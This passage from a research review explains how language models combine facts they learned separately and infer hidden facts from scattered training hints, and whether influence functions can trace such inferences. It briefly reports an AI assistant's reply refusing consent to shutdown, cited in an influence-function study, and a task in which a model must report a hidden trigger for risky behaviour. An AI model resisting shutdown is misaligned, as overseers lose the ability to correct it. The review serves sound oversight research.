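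The researchers tested this explanation in two ways. They first fitted a linear formula that predicts the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. It worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers do more computation for two-hop questions. They then trained only the upper layers on the set-aside facts, supplying each entity as a hidden state instead of a word. This substantially improved accuracy on questions with a set-aside second fact, without any new two-hop examples. The second test is stronger evidence because it gives the upper layers the practice that, according to the explanation, they lack.

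Being able to read the bridge from a hidden state doesn't mean the network can use it. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge at layer 5 for 92 per cent of questions while their network was still only memorizing its examples. This limits what Patchscopes results can show about real models, including the finding that an answer sometimes becomes readable before its bridge.

### Two internal forms of one name

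Lennon is the answer when the network learns who performed "Imagine", and part of the question when it learns whom he married. The network can learn both facts without using the same internal representation of Lennon for each, so it also has to learn that the name means the same thing in both places.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, demonstrated the mismatch in a small network trained on single facts. They took the network's hidden state for the equivalent of "the performer of Imagine" and inserted it where "Lennon" would be in a question about his spouse. The network never gave the right answer. They then added training examples, called identity bridges, that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Lennon → Lennon". These add no information about the world, but with them the network could answer two-hop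 questions it had never seen.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove that identity bridges are necessary and sufficient for joining two facts in a very simple network. The bridge examples train the network to give the same output, "Lennon", for the song and the singer. Training therefore gives the song and the singer similar internal representations, so what the network learns about the singer carries over to the song. Without the bridge examples, the two representations stay unrelated and nothing carries over.

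Formally, for N separate chains of entities aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ, the training examples are:

- first facts: (aᵢ, r₁) → bᵢ
- second facts: (bᵢ, r₂) → cᵢ
- identity bridges: (bᵢ, r₃) → bᵢ

The test is (aᵢ, r₂) → cᵢ. Here r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, such as performer and spouse, and r₃ means "is the same as". Let V be the matrix that the attention layer uses to transform each token, and let cos measure how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. With high probability, training gives:

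| Training examples | Similarity of the two forms, cos(V aᵢ, V bᵢ) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| With identity bridges | 1 − o(1) | 0 |
| Without identity bridges | o(1) | 1 − 1/N |

The term o(1) becomes negligible when the network is wide enough. Random guessing among N answers would give an error of 1 − 1/N. The network reaches zero error at some point in training with bridges, but without them it never does better than guessing, even though it learns all the single facts.

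The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- The network has one attention layer followed by one linear layer.
- Every prompt has exactly two tokens, and all tokens start with unrelated random representations.
- Training adjusts the attention layer first, then freezes it and adjusts the other layer.
- Initial weights and learning rates are small, and the first facts and identity bridges appear often enough compared with the second facts.

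The result also held in an ordinary GPT-2 network trained on the same kind of data. It scored 99.7 per cent with identity bridges and 0 per cent without them.

A larger problem is that the test leaves out the first relation, as does the prompt "The spouse of Imagine is", which Biran and colleagues used to detect shortcuts. The network in the proof represents the song so much like the singer that it gives Lennon's spouse without first retrieving Lennon.

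Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a one-layer network that does receive both relations. This network simply adds up a score from each token in the prompt:

score(Ono) = w(Imagine, Ono) + w(performer, Ono) + w(spouse, Ono)

The last two terms are the same for every song, so only the first can single out Ono. The network must therefore link Imagine directly to Ono, although no training example contained both. This link doesn't form without identity bridges. Lin and colleagues prove that training with the bridges creates it, because the solution that training favours reuses what the network learned about Lennon.

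Such a link is less useful when the network learns many different facts about an entity. If it has also learned the song's producer and studio, it can't represent the song as identical to the singer, the producer and the studio at once. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine, accuracy fell in GPT-2 and in three networks modelled on newer designs. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights helped. These changes also brought the hidden state for "the performer of Imagine" closer to the one for "Lennon", as expected if the network now used the relation to find the singer.

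These results make shortcuts harder to distinguish from composition. A link from Imagine to Ono can form even if no document mentions both, so a co-occurrence count of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut. Lin and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on single facts became more likely to complete prompts like "the novel was born in the city of" with the author's birthplace, even without the word "author". This may also be a direct link, but a model could instead infer that the prompt refers to the author.

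### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that lower layers store facts that upper layers lack, running the same layers again could help. A looped transformer feeds the output of a group of layers back in as their input. The second pass can use every fact available to the first, and training encourages the network to represent an entity the same way in the group's input and output.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this by using one set of four layers twice instead of eight separate layers. The similarity between the retrieved bridge and the same entity as an input rose from about 0 to 0.81. Accuracy improved most on questions with a set-aside second fact, which the ordinary network had failed:

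| Facts set aside | GPT-style, symbols | Llama-style, symbols | GPT-style, sentences | Llama-style, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| First only | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Second only | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Both | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

The sentences came from Wikidata facts, so the improvement isn't limited to meaningless symbols. But the improvement was smaller in the newer Llama-style design, and accuracy was still well below perfect when both facts were set aside.

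A network that loops does more computation than one that runs its layers once. Kohli and colleagues controlled for this by comparing a four-layer network run twice with an ordinary eight-layer network. The looped network learned to combine facts it had only seen alone, and the ordinary one never did, so the benefit must come from reusing the weights and not from the extra computation. Running the four layers four times instead of twice cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to 2,000. Looped networks could also follow longer chains of facts than those in their training data if given more loops, but too many loops made their answers worse.

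Looping doesn't always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a plain looped transformer learned some two-hop inference but stayed far from perfect, especially on facts never combined in training. Its training data had only 2 two-hop examples for each single fact available for combination, compared with 7.2 in Kohli and colleagues' experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

Kohli and colleagues also trained their networks to predict only the final answer, whereas language models normally learn to predict every token. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a review of this type of network, points out that these results don't establish an advantage for reasoning in natural language. The experiments are also too small to show whether GPT-6 Astra's reported looping explains its skill at chaining facts.

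The looped networks also provide some of the best evidence that models learn general forms of inference. After training on two-hop examples about some facts, they could also combine other facts that no example had combined. Ordinary networks trained on the same kind of examples could learn to use such facts as the first step, but not as the second. So how far a pattern in the text generalizes depends on the network as well as the text.

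### Which effects of co-occurrence this explains

These mechanisms could explain why one real fact was enough in the experiment with Nadia. If ordinary text trains a model to use facts about Scala as a second step, the model should have a copy of those facts in its upper layers. Such text also names Scala at the end of some sentences and the start of others, which may help align the two forms. No text trained the model to use facts about Hay as a second step.

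Suppose experimenters taught an ordinary transformer an invented fact about Odersky, such as the name of his dog, and then asked it to name the dog of Scala's creator. If this explanation is right, the model should usually fail, even though it has learned well that Odersky created Scala, because the invented fact is now the second step.

Identity bridges alone probably can't explain the contrast between Hay and Scala. Lin and colleagues argue that pretraining already gives language models something similar, because models learn to repeat words from their prompts. But the models that failed with Hay had been pretrained too. Either repeating a word is not enough to align its two forms, or the missing copy in the upper layers matters more. Storage order may not fully explain the failure either, since Balesni and colleagues tried to make the network store facts in a helpful order and the network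 still failed.

The same reasoning could explain why models do better when a country links two facts than when a year does, if training text uses facts about countries as second steps more often than facts about years. The most useful count for two-hop questions would then be how often the training text uses the second fact as a second step. How often the first and last entities appear together would matter mainly for direct links between them.

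The mechanisms don't explain why recall of single facts rises with the number of documents that mention both entities, because recalling one fact doesn't require a second step. They also aren't needed to explain why putting both facts about Russ in one document helped, since the model could have learned a direct link from Russ to the city.

Missing copies also cannot explain why most models in *Physics of Language Models* failed at two hops when the prompt supplied both facts. Those models did not need to retrieve either fact from their weights, so they must have had trouble carrying the result of one step into the next.

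## Can a model infer what no single document states?

When a model names the city where Russ's spouse was born, it combines two facts, each stated outright in a different training document. If either document were missing, the model could only guess. Other conclusions follow only from many partial hints. Each hint fits several conclusions, and removing any one hint makes little difference.

Researchers call both kinds of inference out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model can see as it answers. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "inductive" for the kind that draws on many hints. In its set-up, a hidden fact z determines the training documents d₁ to dₙ, but none of them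 states z. The trained model then has to answer questions that depend on z but look quite different from the documents.

An ideal reasoner would compare the candidates for z with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(z | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(z) × P(d₁ | z) × … × P(dₙ | z)

P(z) is how plausible a candidate was beforehand, and each later term is how well the candidate predicts one document. A single term may barely favour the true candidate, but multiplying thousands of them leaves only one serious candidate. Pair counts miss this kind of inference because the thing in question and the right answer may never appear together.

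### Paris from distances alone

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on short documents about five cities identified only by codes. City 50337 was Paris, and the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a named one. The named cities were all at least 2,000 km from the coded city, so that no nearby city would reveal its identity. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so a stated distance could be wrong by up to 250 km.

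One of their sample documents puts City 50337 16,900 km from Sydney, and another puts it 11,800 km from Santiago. Suppose that a third puts it 3,200 km from Cairo. These are the approximate true distances for six candidates:

| Candidate | To Sydney | To Santiago | To Cairo | Fits all three documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax, Canada | 16,800 km | 8,700 km | 8,100 km | No |
| Bamako, Mali | 16,900 km | 8,400 km | 4,500 km | No |
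| Edinburgh | 16,900 km | 11,800 km | 3,900 km | No |
| London | 17,000 km | 11,700 km | 3,500 km | No |
| Brussels | 16,700 km | 11,900 km | 3,200 km | Yes |
| Paris | 17,000 km | 11,600 km | 3,200 km | Yes |

The distance to Sydney defines a ring on the globe that passes close to all six cities. The distance to Santiago excludes Halifax and Bamako, and the distance to Cairo excludes Edinburgh and, narrowly, London. Brussels is about 260 km from Paris, so one rounded and noisy distance will rarely distinguish them. But the model had 5,045 documents about each place, covering 500 known cities, and the errors in their distances largely cancel out.

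After training, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time, without writing any steps and without any distances in the prompt. Guessing among the five cities would be right 20 per cent of the time. Direct co-occurrence would have led to the wrong answer, because City 50337, the code for Paris, appeared in documents with Sydney, Santiago and hundreds of other cities but never with the name Paris.

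The task was easier because every prompt stated that the codes stood for real cities, and because Treutlein and colleagues deliberately chose famous ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to choose Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. In terms of Bayes' rule, P(z) was so much higher for Istanbul that the distances did not outweigh it. A model may therefore need much stronger evidence to infer an obscure answer than a famous one.

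### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks replaced geography with chance, arithmetic and logic:

| Task | Example of one training document | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | City 50337 is Paris | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | A coin called KLS landed heads | KLS lands heads 70% of the time | Low accuracy, but sensitive to the size of the bias |
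| Functions | The function f turns 19 into 6 | f divides by 3 and rounds down | Defined most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function named | Every document uses either x − 1 or 3x | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | Gave the right value 80% probability, against 50% by chance |

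The coins show how little a single document can reveal. If a coin lands heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by 8/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that even an ideal reasoner needs at least 122 flips to choose correctly nine times out of ten. When asked directly, all their models preferred 80 per cent, but those trained on the more biased coins preferred it more strongly. The difference was large enough to identify which coins 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had learned from.

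In the functions task, GPT-3.5 could also infer an input from an output, although the task's training examples went only from input to output. This seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to invert simple functions during pretraining, but had no similar knowledge to use when reversing an arbitrary link between two new names.

Success varied even between similar functions. GPT-3.5 correctly defined x − 1 about 65 per cent of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5. It often answered x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had recognized that the function added a small number but could not state which one. Functions that multiply and then add were harder still. Yet in a separate run with larger constants, it could define x + 883, which makes it unlikely that it relied only on definitions and examples common in its pretraining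 data.

The mixture task removed the names, because a code such as City 50337 gives a model an obvious place to attach what it learns. The model had to identify two functions out of five and got credit only if both were right. It did better than the baseline, so a name is not strictly necessary, though the model might still have attached the information to the distinctive format of the prompts.

Treutlein and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four tasks, leaving out functions, and it did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. On three of them it was no better at the training task, so a closer fit to the training data doesn't explain those gains. Size may explain them, but the two models could also differ in design or in how OpenAI fine-tunes them. Llama 3 was tested only on parity, with mixed results. The version with 8 billion weights was better at stating the variables' values, while the one with 70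 billion was better at some tasks that used them.

### The same hints in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. GPT-3.5 again had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and it did no better than the baseline on locations, coins and parity. It beat the baseline on both function tasks but did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. With location hints in the prompt, GPT-4o, a later model, did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

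This result is the opposite of what Balesni and colleagues found with invented couples. In their study, a model could combine two facts in its prompt but not two facts from separate training documents. Combining two stated facts takes only a short chain of retrieval, which a network can carry out as it reads the prompt. Working from hundreds of noisy distances is closer to averaging, which training does naturally as it adds up many small changes to the weights.

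The design of the comparison favours fine-tuning, however. The fine-tuned models had thousands of relevant documents. The researchers also chose tasks that would show what fine-tuning could do, and they did not try to improve the prompts. Increasing the number of hints in the prompt from 10 to 200 barely helped, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. They did not test models that could reason in writing about the hints, and a recent model might do far better that way.

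### One added direction

The fine-tuned model may have had less to learn than the results suggest. GPT-3.5 already contained information about Paris, including its location and food, so fine-tuning only had to connect City 50337 to Paris.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Gemma 3 12B, a newer open model from Google. They repeated the locations and functions tasks and added one in which the model learns to make risky or safe choices and then has to describe its own attitude to risk. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed.

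They then compared what an adapter added to the hidden states of different tokens. Almost all of the additions lay along a single direction, even when the text was an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The adapter was therefore doing something close to adding one fixed list of numbers:

h′ = h + v

Here h is the hidden state before the change, h′ is the hidden state after it, and v is called a steering vector. To test whether such a simple change is enough, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained v directly, with no adapter. For locations and functions, they added v only where the code name appeared. The trained vectors worked as well as or better than the adapters on all three tasks.

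This suggests how training can combine hints without comparing any two documents. Training on each document moves v towards whatever makes that document's distance more probable. The Sydney document could move v towards Halifax as easily as towards Paris, but the Santiago document moves it away from Halifax. After thousands of documents, the changes that remain in v are mostly those that fit all the distances, as the model's existing knowledge of Paris does.

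For functions, the most obvious vector to expect is the difference between the hidden states for the real function and for its code name. Wang, Engels and colleagues calculated this difference and found that the learned vectors pointed in quite different directions. Separate training runs on the same function also gave different vectors. Someone who knew the model's usual representation of Paris might therefore fail to recognize it in v.

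The new experiments also show that the effect is fragile. In the location and function tasks, models with adapters in every layer fitted the training data but almost never made the wider inference. Models with an adapter in one well-chosen layer did make it, perhaps because a single adapter had less capacity to overfit. Neither adapters nor vectors worked well in a fourth task, which required the model to report that it had a hidden trigger for risky behaviour.

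If this explanation is right for most such results, inductive inference should work best when the conclusion is a concept the model already has. Adding one vector may not be enough to reach a conclusion that requires several new ideas, each building on the last. That limit is untested, and larger models have more concepts.

The closest thing to a test of Treutlein and colleagues' five tasks on a newer model used Gemma 3 12B. Evans's March 2026 reading list includes no repeat of the tasks on a more recent leading model. We therefore don't know how well today's best models would do, but the GPT-3.5 results are more likely to understate their ability than to overstate it.

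### Which chatbot is this?

Induction infers a general fact from many observations, while abduction infers the most likely explanation for an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can do abduction when the explanations appeared only in its training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then prompted the model with up to ten replies in one of these styles, presented as its own, and asked for its name.

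GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time after one or more German replies, compared with 49 per cent when it had seen none. It did not show the same ability for the other two chatbots, and examples of Axolotl's style made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini showed no convincing evidence of the ability for any chatbot.

Imran and colleagues suspect that the difference between the models comes from size. But the positive result rests on one chatbot, Pangolin, which GPT-4o favoured before it was given any evidence. Pangolin's habit was also the easiest to recognize, and its description linked the name directly to German. The model might have inferred that the replies came from a German-speaking chatbot and then retrieved the name, or the German text might simply have activated everything associated with German, including Pangolin. Imran and colleagues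 note that only the first process should let a model answer a further question, such as whether its name is an amphibian's.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o in seven stages on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. A model that had already learned the descriptions began an average of 50 per cent of its words with vowels after four stages, while a model that had not learned them needed all seven. For part of this training, the model that had learned the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often than before, although none of the training replies contained the name. This effect later faded, possibly because the model was forgetting the descriptions. GPT-4o mini learned at about the same rate with or without the descriptions.

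These results suggest that a description in one set of documents can change what a model learns from another set, even if no document connects the two. They come from only one model and one habit, though.

### During training or at the moment of answering

A model that names Paris could have inferred the city during training, or it could have stored the distances and worked out the city when asked. Treutlein and colleagues think it more likely happened during training, because GPT-3.5 could not infer the city even when the distances were in its prompt. The steering vectors support this view, since one fixed vector has little room to store thousands of separate distances. According to Evans, the reasoning in two-hop questions probably happens as the model answers, while in some inductive cases part of it happens in training, as the model finds a compact way to represent the data.

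A model can infer part of an answer during training and retrieve the rest when asked. GPT-3.5 gave 57 per cent probability to the right local food for a coded city when the other four options came from neighbouring countries. It probably identified the city during training and retrieved the food when asked. The same order worked for Nadia and Scala, with the newly learned fact first and the fact from pretraining second.

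The distinction matters to anyone who inspects documents for what a model might infer:

| | Conclusion reached in training | Conclusion reached when answering |
|---|---|---|
| What the documents contain | Many hints, each harmless on its own | A few stated facts, each harmless on its own |
| Effect of deleting one document | Almost none | Can break the inference, if no other document states that fact |
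| What the finished model holds | The conclusion, or a link to it | The separate facts |
| Where an inspector could find it | In the model, before anyone uses it | In the model's hidden states as it answers |

An inspector could in principle detect a conclusion the model reached during training by asking it about City 50337 afterward, but the inspector would have to know what to ask, and no document would suggest the question. Conclusions the model reaches while answering are harder to list in advance, because it might combine any two facts it has learned. In either case, removing only the text that states a hazardous fact could leave enough for a model to infer it.

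### Concentrated hints and scattered ones

The fine-tuning data in all of these experiments covered little besides the topic being tested. Documents about City 50337 made up a fifth of their training set, had much the same wording and always used the same code. If each is about 40 tokens long, these 5,045 documents would make up roughly one token in 30 million of the Olmo 3 corpus. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant text could make the inference harder in pretraining, but say that more varied text could also help. They think it unlikely that the models they tested could make such inferences in a situation that mattered for safety.

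*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to take this concern seriously. It examines 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. Fine-tuning shifted their hidden states in a consistent direction, even at the start of unrelated web text, and the shift revealed the topic. This resembles the fixed direction that Wang, Engels and colleagues found with the Trafalgar passage. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift, but sometimes the model also learned less of the intended material. The simple mechanism behind the city result might therefore depend partly on concentrated data. The study did not include the city task, so it doesn't show whether models would still make the inference if ordinary text were mixed into the training data.

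Dilution may also have an abrupt effect. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports thresholds in how models acquire knowledge from mixed data, which depend on the mixing ratio and model size. If the same is true of scattered hints, a small model could learn nothing from hints that are enough for a larger one, and tests on small models would give false reassurance.

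The best evidence on hints spread thinly across many documents comes from grammar. A model can learn that "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct and that "noticed herself" is wrong, even if it has rarely seen a sentence of that form. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 such grammatical patterns in small models trained from scratch on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, the researchers set aside the sentences that showed it directly, then used influence functions to pick the 60,000 remaining sentences that seemed to help most, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus.

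They then removed these 60,000 sentences and trained again. Accuracy on the pattern fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points.

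This experiment never removed the sentences that show a pattern directly, so it shows that scattered hints contribute to learning, but not that they are enough. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Patil and colleagues that removed those sentences instead and found that models could still learn the patterns. Together, the two experiments make a good case that models infer some things from ordinary text that no sentence demonstrates.

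However, grammar is easier to infer than a single hidden fact, because hints about sentence structure occur throughout any corpus and learning that structure helps a model predict almost any text. Hints about a hidden fact may occur in only a handful of documents, which the model can usually predict well enough without inferring what they have in common.

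## Can data attribution find the documents behind a latent inference?

Dai and colleagues used influence functions, a widely used method of data attribution, to select their 60,000 sentences of indirect evidence. If the method also worked for latent inferences, an overseer who saw a model make a dangerous one could find the documents behind it.

Retraining a model without a document measures that document's importance directly, but results vary between runs, so one comparison isn't enough. To measure 50 single deletions from a set of only 1,024 training sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Dai and colleagues spent about 5,700 hours of GPU time checking their scores by retraining. Influence functions avoid retraining by using a single trained model to estimate the effect of deleting a document.

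### The influence-function formula

Instead of deleting a document, imagine counting it slightly less in training. This would shift the network's weights a little, and the shift would change the loss on a question, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer. For a document z and a question q with its answer, the influence score is:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the document's gradient, a list of how much the loss on the document would change if each weight rose slightly.
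- ∇L(q) is the same list for the question and its answer.
- H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for every weight. It describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place and one document can't move them far. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, allows for this.
- The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

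A positive score means that deleting the document would raise the loss, so the document supported the answer. In a corpus of n documents, the estimated rise is I(z, q) / n. Some papers reverse the sign, including *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025).

Suppose a network has two weights. The question's gradient is (1, 2), document A's is (3, 0), and document B's is (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 3 and B scores 2. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, A's score falls to 0.3 while B's stays at 2. B now ranks higher because the rest of the corpus hardly constrains the weight that B moves.

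The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss, but developers stop training language models before that. Researchers therefore usually replace H with a similar matrix that can always be inverted. With this replacement, the score estimates how the model would change if it fitted the document slightly better while staying close to its current weights and predictions. That change may differ from the effect of deleting the document and retraining.

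Size is the other obstacle. For a network with 100 million weights, H has 10 million billion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. These are three common ways around the problem:

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing, so all directions count equally | None |
| TrackStar | A table of how the gradients of documents and questions vary together | One pass over the training text |
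| K-FAC | Two small tables for each layer | One pass over the training text |

Gradient similarity measures whether the document and the question push the weights in similar directions. TrackStar compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers before comparing them. It also gives less weight to whatever the questions have in common, such as template wording.

K-FAC treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates that part using two tables of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A refined version called EK-FAC makes a second pass over the text to correct this approximation.

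Researchers usually compare these methods with BM25, a search formula from the 1990s. BM25 scores a document higher the more of the question's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it can find a document that mentions Lennon and Ono but can't show whether the model learned anything from that document.

### Finding the documents that state a fact

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Before that, the largest networks studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million weights. One of the replies it examined was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top-scoring training passages shared words with the reply, such as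 "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects. For the largest model, the top-scoring passages included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues also found that many passages, rather than a handful, influenced a typical output. A passage had a significant influence only if it mentioned things related to the prompt before things related to the answer, which fits the reversal curse. But they could search only a fraction of the training text, and they had no independent record of what the model had learned from each passage.

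Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar and searched a whole corpus. They trained a model with eight billion weights on 365 million web passages, then looked for the passages behind 5,415 facts. They scored each method in two ways. The first was whether any of its ten top passages stated the fact. For the second, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much more probable the right answer became:

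| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares the meaning of texts | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient similarity | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding text that states a fact, while TrackStar found text that affected the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent for sentences known to state the fact.

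However, the second measure favours gradient methods, because one training step on a passage changes the loss on a question by roughly the product of their two gradients, which is close to what these methods compute. The measure also shows how one more training step affects a finished model, which may differ from the passage's effect during training. If the model has already learned a fact well, training on it again makes little difference.

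Some of TrackStar's results show how a model might reach an answer that no passage states. When asked for Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema's native language, the model could draw on a passage that gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. It also correctly named Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, which suggests the model guessed from the name. In other cases the top passage was irrelevant, so a surprising result could be a real clue or noise.

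TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often for larger models and for models trained on more text. The same may not be true of reasoning, because Ruis and colleagues found that influential documents for mathematics questions often showed a method instead of containing the answer.

### Training with and without a property

These studies never checked whether the model depended on the passages with high scores. In November 2026, *Under the Influence* reported a controlled test with three steps:

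1. Isolate a property by splitting the corpus into text that has it and text that doesn't.
2. Train one model on everything and another only on the text without the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Check whether the highest influence scores for those questions go to the text with the property.

The models were small. The researchers used GPT-2 small for up to 1.3 billion tokens of training text and GPT-2 medium, which has roughly 350 million weights, for up to 5.6 billion. Four of the properties were points of grammar, and the others were facts about the world. The researchers mostly ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a right answer and on a matching wrong one:

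ΔI(z) = I(z, right answer) − I(z, wrong answer)

These are the results for the largest models. The last column gives the best result among gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC:

| Property | Accuracy with it in the text | Accuracy without it | Top ten sentences that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% |
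| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts in a general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts in Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

For facts, 26 per cent is far better than chance, because the researchers mixed the relevant sentences with five million others. But most of the top sentences didn't mention both entities. Of K-FAC's choices for the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent mentioned only one and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think these scored highly because their method gives every sentence equal weight, so a single name counts for a lot in a very short one.

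A sentence that mentions only Paris may have helped the model by making "Paris" a more likely answer in general. The researchers found similar indirect support for grammar. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model choose "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". A low score in the last column may therefore partly reflect a narrow definition of relevant text.

BM25 found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", and matched the best method for "Which girls ran?" It did worse on the other properties, including facts. That seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, but comparing right and wrong answers puts BM25 at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country's name, so nothing else affects the difference in BM25's scores. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by their match with the right answer alone.

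The facts were also hard to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only three or four points, partly because the filtered models learned some facts that the models trained on the full text missed. For instance, with "Warsaw" removed from the text, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs may have affected which questions they kept.

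The design also assumes that the property comes from particular training examples rather than from interactions among them. The researchers state this assumption and acknowledge that a model may acquire some properties by combining what it has learned, in which case no filter can fully isolate the text responsible. They chose properties that seemed likely to depend on specific examples.

A two-hop inference breaks this assumption. If no document connects Imagine with Ono, no part of the corpus contains the whole inference. The documents about the song and those about the marriage each supply only half of it.

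### Five copies of each fact

Suppose a corpus contains five documents stating that Lennon performed "Imagine" and five others stating that he married Ono. Nothing else in the corpus mentions either fact. Suppose also that a model learns a fact if at least one copy is present, and always combines two facts it knows. This is what happens when some of the ten documents are deleted:

| Documents deleted | Performer copies left | Marriage copies left | Can the model name Ono? |
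|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Any one document | 4 or 5 | 5 or 4 | Yes |
| Four copies of each fact | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| All five performer copies | 0 | 5 | No |
| All five marriage copies | 5 | 0 | No |

Deleting any one of the ten documents changes nothing, so a perfect measurement of single deletions would give each a score of zero. The scores would add up to zero, even though the model could not make the inference if all ten were deleted. Deleting the right five documents is enough to prevent the inference, although it can survive the deletion of some sets of eight.

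Real training is more gradual. Suppose instead that the model has a 50 per cent chance of learning a fact from each copy of its document, independently of the other copies. With five copies of each document, the model learns each fact with a probability of 97 per cent, and both with a probability of 94 per cent. Deleting one performer copy lowers the probability of learning both by 3 percentage points. Adding up five such effects predicts a loss of 15 points, but deleting all five performer copies causes a loss of 94.

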